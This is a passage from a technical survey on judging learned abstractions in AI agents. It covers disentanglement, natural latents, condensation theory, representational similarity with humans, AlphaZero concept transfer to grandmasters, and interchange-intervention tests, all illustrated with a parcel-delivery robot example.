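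log [ T(x′ | x, a) / T(x′ | x, a₀) ].

Factors that the action does not affect have the same probabilities in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel. The distortion introduced by turning states into pixels also cancels. The remaining ratio depends only on how the affected factor changed.

The method recovered the controllable factors from images of three small grid worlds (Taxi, Four Rooms and DoorKey) better than the earlier methods tested. Its guarantee requires that each factor is affected by at least one action, and that the learned solution is sparse, meaning that each action changes at most one coordinate. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that training favours sparse solutions but do not prove it.

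The parcel robot does not meet the first condition because it cannot control the lamp. Compared with doing nothing, *move* flips only the first bit in both codes, so the robot cannot tell whether that bit is the room or "room XOR lamp". If it had a lamp switch, pressing it would flip two bits of the XOR code, showing that this code mixes the room and the lamp.

Without a switch, the robot can still look at how factors depend on the past. In *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024) learn the factors together with a graph that has arrows from actions and past factors to present ones, and keep the number of arrows small. In the plain code, whether the robot holds the parcel after *grab* depends on two earlier bits, the parcel and the room, while in the XOR code it depends on all three. The plain code has the sparser graph,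 so a learner that prefers fewer arrows would choose it. If there were no parcel, each remaining bit would depend only on its own past in both codes, so their graphs would be equally sparse.

Lachapelle and colleagues prove their results for continuous factors that do not affect each other within a single time step, so the robot is only an illustration. When the graph does not allow all the factors to be separated, the theory predicts which ones may stay mixed. The experiments used synthetic data, where the true factors are known.

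These conditions also matter when people look for meaningful features inside a trained neural network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a feature can be interpretable without being unique or identifiable.

### Probing each part for the other's factor

An evaluator can test for separation more directly by checking whether one part of a representation can be used to predict a factor that another part is meant to represent. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) does this for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. One encoder represents the dynamics, such as friction, and another represents the goal, such as a target speed. After training, the researchers froze both encoders and trained small neural networks to predict each factor from each encoder's output.

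| Part of the representation | Predicts dynamics | Predicts goal |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics part | 94.8% | 43.6% |
| Goal part | 34.5% | 97.1% |
| Chance | 20% | 25% |

Each part is much better at predicting its own factor, but also contains some information about the other. On a scale from chance (0%) to perfect prediction (100%), the dynamics part scores about 25% on the goal, and the goal part scores about 18% on the dynamics. Gui and colleagues attribute this overlap mainly to a training objective that allows some similarity between examples with different factors. Partial separation still seems useful, since rewards on new combinations of dynamics and goals fell sharply when a single encoder replaced the two.

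Each encoder receives the label of its own factor as an input, so the high accuracies are less impressive than they look. The experiment shows how well a method can keep two known factors apart, but it doesn't test whether an agent would discover them.

Evaluators need to check both that each part predicts its own factor and that it does not predict the other part's factor, because low accuracy on the other factor is not enough to show separation. In the XOR code, the first bit predicts the lamp no better than chance, and the lamp bit predicts the room no better than chance. The code fails only because the first bit does not predict the room either.

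### Which factors deserve their own coordinate?

Factors that people want to separate are often correlated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) gives the example of foot length and body height. A model trained only on ordinary people may merge the two into a single "size" factor, although anyone can imagine a tall person with small feet.

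The parcel robot creates a correlation of this kind by acting optimally. When it starts in the store, it is always in one of three equally common situations, which a single "progress" variable can describe in the 1.58 bits calculated earlier. The robot is at the dock for a third of its steps and lacks the parcel for another third, so separate bits for the room and the parcel take 0.92 bits each, or 1.84 in total. A model that treated these two bits as independent would also give a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 to the robot being at the dock without the parcel, which never happens.

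Träuble and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the true factors are correlated and a model assumes that its coordinates are independent, it can match the data perfectly only by entangling the factors. A wrong representation then fits the data better than the right one, whereas with independent factors the two can fit equally well.

Their experiments with 4,260 models support this. They trained 180 of the models on images in which an object's size and the viewing angle were strongly correlated. Even the model with the best DCI score mixed the two factors across two coordinates. Some models still handled combinations of factors that were absent from training, so entanglement does not always prevent generalisation. Using a few labels after training could separate the factors, and so could training on pairs of images that differ in only some of them.

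Träuble and colleagues give three reasons to separate factors even when they are correlated. The correlation may not hold where the model is later used, a user may want to change one factor without the other, and a decision may need to be fair with respect to a factor such as sex. For instance, if a worker takes the parcel from the robot at the dock, no value of the "progress" variable describes the result. Separate bits for the room and the parcel can describe it, but this encoding uses about a quarter of a bit more.

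A reasonable rule is therefore to separate factors that could change independently, even if they never have. The room and the parcel qualify, but rotations about different axes do not. A robot that has never been at the dock without the parcel cannot learn from its own records that it could be there without it. Someone has to build in that assumption or give the robot the missing experience, for example by taking the parcel away at the dock during training.

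## Would another agent arrive at the same concepts?

Two parcel robots could make identical predictions about the warehouse even if one used the plain code from the previous section and the other used the XOR code, but only the first would have a separate bit for the room. Models that agree on every observation can still have completely different internal structures, a problem made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

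The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world has a limited number of useful summaries, and that capable agents, even very different ones, will mostly end up with roughly the same ones, including many of the concepts people use. This suggests another way to test an abstraction: ask whether other agents that model the same world would also have it.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies this question with two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but their latent variables may differ. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

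### Natural latents

The answer depends on two properties. A latent Λ mediates between the observations if they are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

A latent Λ mediates between the observations when it accounts for everything they have in common. Both agents' latents must mediate, because a latent that leaves some of their correlation unexplained is an incomplete model.

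A latent is redundant if each observation alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. One example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, knowing about the molecules in one chunk doesn't help you predict those in a distant chunk.

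The parcel robot's lamp is a natural latent if each room has a suitable light sensor. Suppose each sensor gives a two-digit reading. The first digit is 1 when the lamp is off and 8 when it is on, and the second is 0 or 5 at random, independently for each sensor. Either reading is enough to determine whether the lamp is on, and once you know that, the two readings are independent. The lamp is therefore a natural latent over the two readings, even though it doesn't affect the delivery task and the lamp-blind abstraction discards it.

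Other candidates fail one of the conditions. The store's whole reading mediates, because once it is known, the dock's reading adds no information about it. But it is not redundant, because the dock's reading doesn't determine the store's second digit. A constant is redundant, since any observation determines it, but it doesn't mediate, because it leaves the two first digits correlated.

### Why every other model must contain the lamp

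Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant, so you can compute R as either f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂). Given a value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal R, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. R therefore has a single value for each value of Λ.

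From this it follows that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural:

- If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates, so it determines Alice's.
- If Alice has the guarantee, it must hold for every latent Bob might use. Bob could use the whole of X₁, which trivially mediates, or the whole of X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each observation alone, which makes it redundant.

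For example, a maintenance robot might explain the two light readings by the exact current in the lamp's cable. Its latent has many more values than "on" and "off", but each one determines whether the lamp is on. The parcel robot can't work out the current from the lamp's state, so translation works in only one direction. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how they label their values.

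The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find it easily. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents trying to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

They also give two informal reasons to expect agents to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so an agent that can carry only a little information from one observation to its prediction of another will tend to use it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it suits an agent that has to keep working when one of its inputs fails.

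### When the conditions hold only approximately

Exact redundancy is rare, so the theorem would be of little use if small errors ruined it. For two observations, the doubt about R that remains once you know Λ satisfies

H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

The first term on the right is zero if Λ mediates exactly, and the other two are zero if R is exactly redundant.

Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each batch had more heads or tails. She initially treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the batches. The first batch determines its own majority, and the second nearly always has the same one. The first batch's majority is uncertain given the second only when the coin is close to fair, and this uncertainty averages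 0.058 bits across all biases. An agent that knows the bias therefore has at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority, and the actual figure is about 0.04. The paper's general formula gives a looser bound of 0.12 bits because it counts the larger redundancy error twice.

In the parcel robot example, suppose the lamp is on half the time and each sensor reports only "on" or "off", with an independent 1% chance of error. One report leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, so another agent's latent must leave at most 0.16 bits. At an error rate of 11%, this bound reaches 1 bit, which is the lamp's entire entropy, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

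Combining several reports can restore the guarantee. With an error rate of 10% and nine reports from each sensor, the bound is only about 0.01 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same approach for 1,000 rolls of a biased die. Treating the first 500 and the last 500 rolls as two observations gives a much better bound than treating each roll as a separate observation.

Even large blocks of data do not determine every latent. Carol's flips determine the coin's bias fairly precisely, but not to six decimal places, so the exact bias is not a natural latent in the strict sense. A looser definition includes it because it requires only that each observation reveal as much about the latent as all of them together. In 2025 the two researchers thought they had proved that whenever a latent approximately meets the looser definition, some latent approximately meets the strict one. The proof had a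 fatal flaw, and they marked the problem as still open. The theorems above do not depend on this result, but a correct proof would show that the strict definition applies much more widely.

### Where natural latents are missing

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if a deterministic constraint links the observations and they are independent given the value of that constraint. The original light sensors meet this condition because their first digits always carry the same information. If the sensors have a 1% error rate, any pair of reports is possible, so there is no constraint. The reports are still strongly correlated, so the lamp is only an approximate natural latent. "Size" is a useful concept even though foot length and body height are further from meeting the condition, since they are correlated but neither comes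 close to determining a shared quantity.

Alice and Bob must also divide the data into observations in the same way. Suppose Bob treats the two first digits as one observation and the two second digits as the other. These observations are independent, so Bob needs no latent to connect them and has no reason under the theorem to posit a lamp. For the gas, the chunks must be large enough to reveal the temperature precisely and far enough apart to be independent given the temperature.

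These conditions raise doubts about how much of the natural abstraction hypothesis the theorems support. Earlier theorems in the same research programme applied only to infinitely many variables, so a critic objected that they implied nothing about the finite number of windows in the world. The 2025 theorems avoid this objection because they work for two observations and have explicit error bounds. It is harder to tell whether everyday concepts resemble temperature closely enough to meet the conditions. If we loosen the conditions until "window" qualifies, many other latents may qualify too. Which of them an agent uses could then depend on its architecture, training and goals.

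### Condensation

A single latent is also too simple for most data. The words of a story may share a topic, while two neighbouring words share something more specific. Condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, therefore allows many latents. It labels each latent with its scope, the set of observations it contributes to. Together, the latents whose scope includes an observation must be enough to reconstruct it.

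To answer a question about a set Q of observations, an agent has to read every latent whose scope overlaps Q. The conditioned score adds up how many bits that takes:

C(Q) = Σ H(Y_S | all latents whose scope strictly contains S),

where Y_S is the latent with scope S and the sum runs over all scopes that overlap Q. An agent that reads a narrow latent always reads the broader ones that contain its scope as well, so the narrow latent only has to add what those leave out. The score can never be lower than H(X_Q), the information in the observations themselves.

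*Elementary condensation* (2026) gives an example with three words. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each word is then one of two from that topic (cat or dog, hammer or saw). Each word carries 2 bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. The table shows how many bits an agent must read to answer questions about different words. The last row shows ordinary compression, which puts everything into one record that the agent must read in full.

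| How the agent stores the data | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic once for all words, plus one choice per word | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Each word whole | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic for words 2 and 3 only, word 1 whole | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| One compressed record | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first row reaches the lower bound for every question. The compressed record is just as short overall, so the two tie under a compression criterion, but the one that stores the topic as a separate concept gets a better conditioned score.

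There are two ways to exceed the lower bound. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) shows that

C(Q) − H(X_Q) = D(Q) + H(Y_Q | X_Q),

where Y_Q stands for all the latents the agent reads. D(Q) measures any dependence between those latents that the broader ones do not explain. In the third row, a question about words 1 and 2 makes the agent read the topic twice, so D is 1 bit. The term H(Y_Q | X_Q) measures how much the agent reads beyond what it asked about. For a question about word 1, the compressed record includes 2 such bits, the choices for the other two words.

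A condensation is perfect if both terms are zero for every question. Any single observation in a latent's scope must then determine that latent, and latents must be independent of each other except through broader ones. The three words qualify because you can determine the topic from any one of them, but flips of a biased coin don't, because one flip gives little information about the bias.

The light sensors with two-digit readings also allow a perfect condensation, in which the lamp has both readings as its scope and each second digit has only its own. The same construction works for any natural latent Λ. Give Λ the scope {X₁, X₂}, and store each observation under its own scope. A question about X₁ then takes

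H(Λ) + H(X₁ | Λ) = H(X₁) + H(Λ | X₁)

bits, which exceeds the lower bound only by the redundancy error. A question about both observations exceeds it by the mediation error plus at most one redundancy error. An approximate natural latent therefore gives an approximate condensation.

A condensation also gives something close to a natural latent. If the condensation is perfect, the observations are independent given all the latents whose scope includes at least two of them. You can also recover these latents after losing any one observation, because each has at least one other observation that reveals it. This is weaker than redundancy, which requires each observation alone to be enough to recover them. In the three-word example, the only shared latent is the topic, and each word reveals it, so the topic is a natural latent in the full sense.

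### What two good condensations must share

Eisenstat's main result is an agreement theorem about two perfect condensations of the same observations. For any set S of those observations, the collection of latents whose scope contains all of S in one condensation determines the corresponding collection in the other, and vice versa. For two observations, the reasoning is the same as for natural latents. You can recover one agent's collection from either observation alone, and the observations are independent given the other agent's collection, so the second collection determines the first.

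The theorem compares whole collections of latents because individual latents need not match. In the light-sensor example, an agent could replace the store's second digit with "second digit XOR lamp" and keep a perfect score, because it always reads the lamp too and can undo the XOR. But it could not replace the lamp with such a mixture, because the dock's reading would no longer determine the latent. Agents therefore agree on the broadest latents but may encode the details beneath them differently.

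When the scores are close to the lower bound but do not reach it, the theorem's result holds approximately. Some information may have leaked into latents with neighbouring scopes, so recovering one agent's concept may require slightly more of the other agent's latents.

As with natural latents, the agents must start from the same observations. *condensation and relevance* says both theories aim to derive shared abstract concepts from a few shared variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. The agents have to agree that these variables exist, but they don't have to agree on every question about them.

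### One concept here, several there

Because perfect condensation is rare, *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) studies a weaker property called almost perfect condensation. It requires that there are not too many latents, that any sufficiently large part of a latent's scope nearly determines that latent, and that latents are nearly independent apart from what they share through broader ones. An example is a set of biased dice, each of which contributes to many observations. Many observations together reveal a die's bias well, though any single one reveals little.

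Low conditioned scores guarantee that the last two of the three conditions hold, according to *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*. The converse requires a stronger version of the condition about determining latents. This link is useful because the score measures how efficiently an agent can answer questions, while the conditions are easier to connect to agreement between agents.

The latents of two almost perfect condensations correspond one to one if, within each condensation, every two latents have scopes that differ by enough observations. Otherwise, determining a single latent in one condensation may require a small group of latents from the other.

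Scopes often overlap heavily. In a picture of a tree, one latent might give the tree's rough position and shape, and another might describe a large branch. An agent that sees none of the branch may misjudge the tree's shape, so the two concepts are hard to separate. They separate cleanly only if the branch is much smaller than the tree.

Eisenstat's clearest example of a few-to-one match is a random walk, in which a walker repeatedly steps left or right at random. Given the walker's position at any moment, the path before that moment is independent of the path after it, so positions make good latents. One agent might store the position halfway through the walk, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another might store positions at different moments. Both sets of latents satisfy the independence condition exactly, but they don't match one to one. Suppose one agent stored the position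 after 50 steps, and the other stored the positions after 48 and 52. If the walker was at 10 both times, it must have been at 8, 10 or 12 after 50 steps. The second agent can therefore estimate the first agent's latent closely, but it needs two of its own latents.

Such agents could still translate between their concepts, much as one word in a language may need a short phrase in another. But a person looking inside the second agent for a single variable matching "position after 50 steps" would not find one. Eisenstat leaves open how far this analysis extends beyond the random walk, and says the theory needs examples less artificial than the dice.

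### Do trained networks converge?

The theorems give conditions for agreement, but only experiments can show how often real agents meet them. Wentworth and Lorell point to several signs that convergence is common. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already singled out the likely meanings. Researchers have found what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks. Engineers can also merge some networks into one that works, but those networks were usually fine-tuned from the same model, so this is weak evidence about networks trained independently.

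Wentworth and Lorell also cite the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when their designs and types of training data differ. The evidence comes from comparing which inputs each network represents as similar.

This kind of similarity is weaker than sharing concepts. Rotating a representation preserves all the distances between inputs but can mix every coordinate with every other, as in the proof by Locatello and colleagues described earlier. Two networks could therefore represent exactly the same pictures as similar without sharing a single coordinate.

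The best evidence that different networks learn the same individual features concerns simple ones. Vision networks with different designs repeatedly learn to detect edges and curves, which is unsurprising because these detectors are close to the best possible way to encode small patches of an image. There is less evidence for complex features, and researchers may be more likely to notice and report features they recognise. One vision network has neurons that respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it would be hard to predict that another network would combine the same two things.

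Shared training data could also explain much of the agreement. Most of the networks in these comparisons learned from photographs and text that people made about things that interest them, so the networks may be converging on a human view of the world. A shared task can have the same effect. Two parcel robots trained only to deliver would probably both ignore the lamp because they have the same job. The evidence would be stronger if agents with different data and different tasks found the same latents.

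Condensation offers a way to test individual concepts, and *Elementary condensation* describes a first attempt to apply it to language models. A small model trained on the animals-and-tools data learned the topic, and a linear probe could read it from the model's activations with perfect accuracy. But the activations do not show a concept's scope, so the experimenter assigned each feature to the word positions with which it had high mutual information.

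Further experiments compared three ways of extracting features from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activations vary most. The third method, choosing random directions, served as a control. The experimenter turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept and measured how many bits it saved compared with storing every word whole.

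On artificial data with seven known concepts, the SAE achieved 86% of the possible saving, well ahead of PCA and random directions. It also did best on the opening words of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".

PCA won on a test in which the language model GPT-2 had to recognise that a word from a pool of 50 had come up again. Each method could describe the word with four yes-or-no concepts. The SAE's concepts picked out individual words, such as "gym" and "pen", while PCA's split the pool into broad groups. Identifying one word out of 50 takes about 5.6 bits. Four concepts that each pick out a single word supply only about 0.56 bits, while four that each cover a fifth of the pool can supply up to 2.9.

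Two reasonable methods thus found different concepts in the same network's activations on the same data, so concepts can depend on the method used to find them. This doesn't contradict the agreement theorem, because four yes-or-no concepts cannot come close to a perfect score here.

On random 12-word stretches of web text, no method saved a meaningful number of bits. The experimenter attributes this to using word positions as the observations, since a shared concept in ordinary text can appear at any position. Phrases or clauses might work better.

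None of these experiments tested the agreement theorem itself. *Elementary condensation* proposes training two SAEs from different random starting points and checking whether their best concepts and scopes match. A match would be direct evidence that similar learners converge, but two SAEs trained on the same network have far more in common than two different kinds of agent.

### Does being natural make a concept better?

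Even if all capable agents shared a concept, it might not be a good one. Many philosophers hold that some concepts are better than others for building knowledge because they correspond to more natural properties. A common example compares "green" with "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. "Green" seems the better concept, and a popular explanation is that green things have something real in common and grue things do not. Pérez Carballo (2020) argues against this kind of explanation in *Conceptual Evaluation*.

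Naturalness often favours the wrong concepts. If the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, every concept in psychology is worse than every concept in physics. If a property is more natural when its physical definition is simpler, then "pain in carbon-based beings" is a better concept than "pain", because its definition leaves out the other ways of being in pain. Similarly, "methane" has a simpler definition than "saturated hydrocarbon", but chemists often find "saturated hydrocarbon" more useful.

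Good concepts also help to explain what needs explaining, and what needs explaining seems to depend on what people already know and expect. People want an explanation if three sisters win the three prizes in a raffle, but not if three strangers do. A concept could correspond to a perfectly natural property and still never help to explain anything that needs explaining.

Naturalness also makes it hard to explain good concepts in some fields, such as mathematics. The concept "metal" supports predictions because a mechanism involving free electrons makes conductivity, shininess and malleability occur together. Mathematical concepts can be just as fruitful, but no causal mechanism explains their success. Pérez Carballo considers none of these arguments decisive, but thinks that together they are a good reason to look for another account.

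Pérez Carballo's arguments do not apply directly to natural latents. They are directed at a kind of naturalness that belongs to the world independently of what anyone knows, whereas a natural latent depends on which observations are chosen and on the probabilities that agents assign to them. For example, "pain" could be a natural latent over someone's words and facial expressions, whatever its physical basis.

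However, natural latents are not always the concepts an agent needs. The lamp is a natural latent over the light readings, but a robot that only delivers parcels has no reason to predict those readings. The robot does need to know whether it is holding the parcel, but if only one sensor in its gripper can detect this, the information is not redundant, because no other observation reveals it.

Hardness is another useful concept that can fail the test. Pérez Carballo describes how engineers may measure the hardness of steel by scratching it or by pressing a steel ball into it, and the two methods can disagree about which of two samples is harder. When they do, the methods don't support a single hardness ranking, so hardness is not a natural latent over their results. An agent with a separate concept for each method would predict both sets of results better, but an engineer choosing steel for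 one job may only need the concept that matters for that job.

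## Can people understand the abstraction, and is their reading true?

Researchers may call an abstraction "human-aligned" because it resembles concepts people already have, because people can learn to use it, or because people's description of it matches what drives the agent. An abstraction can have one of these properties without the others. Someone might give one of the parcel robot's internal signals a familiar label, such as "holding", and be wrong about what the signal does. AlphaZero uses chess ideas that grandmasters find unnatural, yet grandmasters seem able to learn some of them.

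### Comparing what seems similar to what

The units of a neural network don't correspond one to one with the cells of a brain or with a person's answers to questions. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in neuroscience in 2008, instead compares which items each system treats as similar. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes the steps:

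1. Present the same items to both systems and record each system's pattern of responses to each item.
2. For every pair of items, compute a distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the two patterns.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two systems' lists of distances. This compares only the order of the distances, not their size.

*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) gives the example that a network's activations should be more similar for "bicycle" and "unicycle" than for "bicycle" and "giraffe". Suppose network A has three units, which respond with (1, 2, 6) to a bicycle, (1, 3, 5) to a unicycle and (6, 2, 1) to a giraffe. The first two patterns have a correlation of 0.94, so their distance (one minus the correlation) is about 0.06. The table compares A's distances with invented distances for people and for another network, B.

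| Pair | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, unicycle | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Bicycle, giraffe | 0.9 | 1.79 | 0.3 |
| Unicycle, giraffe | 1.0 | 1.94 | 0.9 |
| Spearman correlation with people | | 1 | 0.5 |

Network A gets a perfect score because it puts the pairs in the same order as people do. Network B puts the bicycle closer to the giraffe than to the unicycle, and scores 0.5. Three items are far too few for a real test, since a random order of their three pairs would match perfectly one time in six, while a hundred items give 4,950 pairs to compare.

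*Extremely coarse learning objectives* compared vision networks with human brain scans, recordings from macaques and people's similarity judgements. It found that networks can develop human-aligned representations even when their training requires only very coarse distinctions. But according to *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), better performance doesn't guarantee closer alignment. The paper also cites evidence that networks' representations predict neural responses much better than the reverse. Researchers usually measure only the first direction, so a network may score well even if parts of it have no counterpart in the brain.

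As with the network comparisons in the previous section, a high score doesn't show that two systems share an axis. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes measures by Khosla and colleagues that depend on the choice of axes. By these measures, brains and networks appear to share some axes.

Each probe tests for one concept. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes can accurately read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it trained without human games. Such a match may not extend through a whole network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell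 to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move.

### Convex concepts

An agent may discover a useful concept that people don't yet have, and this concept would score badly if judged by its similarity to existing ones. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposes a criterion that new concepts can also meet. He represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness, with similar things close together. He argues that natural concepts correspond to convex regions of such a space, meaning that anything between two members of a concept is also a member. If two shades both count as red, so does every shade between them.

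Convex concepts are easy to learn and remember. A person can store one typical example of each concept and assign everything else to the concept whose example is nearest. If distance is measured in a straight line, this divides the space into convex regions. The typical example can be the average of the cases seen so far, so a few cases are enough to start sorting new ones.

The parcel robot's four situations form the corners of a square, with the room on one axis and the parcel on the other. *Holding* is one side of the square, so it is convex. The *move* group consists of two opposite corners, "store, parcel held" and "dock, parcel not held". It isn't convex, because changing one variable at a time to get from one corner to the other leads through a *grab* or a *deliver* situation. In this example, requiring convexity rules out the same merge that left the robot wandering between rooms.

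Whether a concept is convex depends on the axes, though. "Room XOR lamp" is not convex on a square with axes for room and lamp, because it takes up two opposite corners. In the XOR code it has its own axis and is convex. An evaluator therefore has to choose the dimensions before applying the criterion. Gärdenfors takes many of them from human perception, so the criterion favours concepts that suit human minds, whether or not they suit the agent.

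### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" represents a concept as a vector v in the space of AlphaZero's activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and chooses one. The paper looks for a v whose inner product with the activations is higher at every step of the chosen continuation than in the rejected ones. For plans that avoid something, the inner product should be lower instead. The method keeps v sparse by minimising the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so that each concept contains as little irrelevant information as possible. To favour advanced ideas, it uses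 positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

Two filters then removed most of the candidates:

- **Teachability.** The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Useful concepts improved its play more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
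- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each vector from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of directions in human games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions worked better however many they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts.

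| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they improved from 25% to 47%. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because this average and these counts imply a value of at least 0.32 across concepts. At 0.32, the gain would still be statistically significant, but less clearly so.

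Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. Only one grandmaster studied each concept, some puzzles may have been harder than others, and an answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. The largest gap in the design is that the AI student studied unrelated AlphaZero positions for comparison but no grandmaster did. The players may therefore simply have learned to look for surprising moves. The researchers raise this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it.

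A person may also learn to use a concept without being able to say what it is. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural developing move. After studying examples of the concept, the grandmaster improved from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4, but the researchers acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common.

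### Swapping one value between two runs

A familiar or learnable concept may still be a false description of the agent. A probe could read "holding" perfectly from the parcel robot's network even if the network never uses that signal to choose an action. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a network's internal workings. Its theory requires a description to predict what happens when someone changes those workings.

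The usual test is an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on a base input and on a source input, and record the internal value of interest in the source run.
2. Run the base input again, but replace that value with the one from the source run.
3. Make the same replacement in the high-level description and check whether it predicts the network's new output.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the prediction is right.

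Suppose a small network chooses the robot's actions, and its designers believe that one unit stores *holding*. In the base run, the robot is in the store without the parcel, so it chooses *grab*. In the source run, it is at the dock with the parcel and chooses *deliver*. If the designers are right, copying only that unit's value from the source run into the base run should make the robot choose *move*, as it would in the store with the parcel. If the robot still chooses *grab*, the network probably doesn't use the unit. If it chooses *deliver*, the unit must also carry information about the room.

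Testing a description takes more than one swap. If we leave out the lamp, the robot has four possible situations, which make 16 pairs of base and source. In eight of these pairs, the base and source runs agree about the parcel, so the swap should change nothing. A unit that the network ignores therefore scores 50%, and so does a unit that carries the whole situation. An accuracy score means little unless we know what a wrong description would have scored.

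Networks often spread a variable over many units. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, therefore learns an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. In the original method, this map must be a rotation. Researchers swap one or more of the new coordinates and convert the result back to activations. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether the pairs match, meaning that both contain identical objects or both contain different ones. They found that the network compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results, a structure they could not find in groups of individual units.

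### A test that any network can pass

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes trivial if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
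- Every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

For example, suppose a layer in the parcel robot's network has a different activation pattern for each of the eight states. A sufficiently flexible map can recognise the state from its pattern, change *holding*, and write in the pattern for the new state. The network then behaves as predicted, even if it has only memorised an action for each state. An algorithm that stores "room XOR lamp" would pass the test in the same way, so the test no longer shows which variables the robot uses.

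Flexible maps also score well in practice on models where they should fail. In one experiment, language models had to work out who receives something in a sentence. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, Juana receives it. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model.

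The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. When the training and test sentences contained different names, accuracy was low. Testing a map on unfamiliar inputs can therefore expose some false matches.

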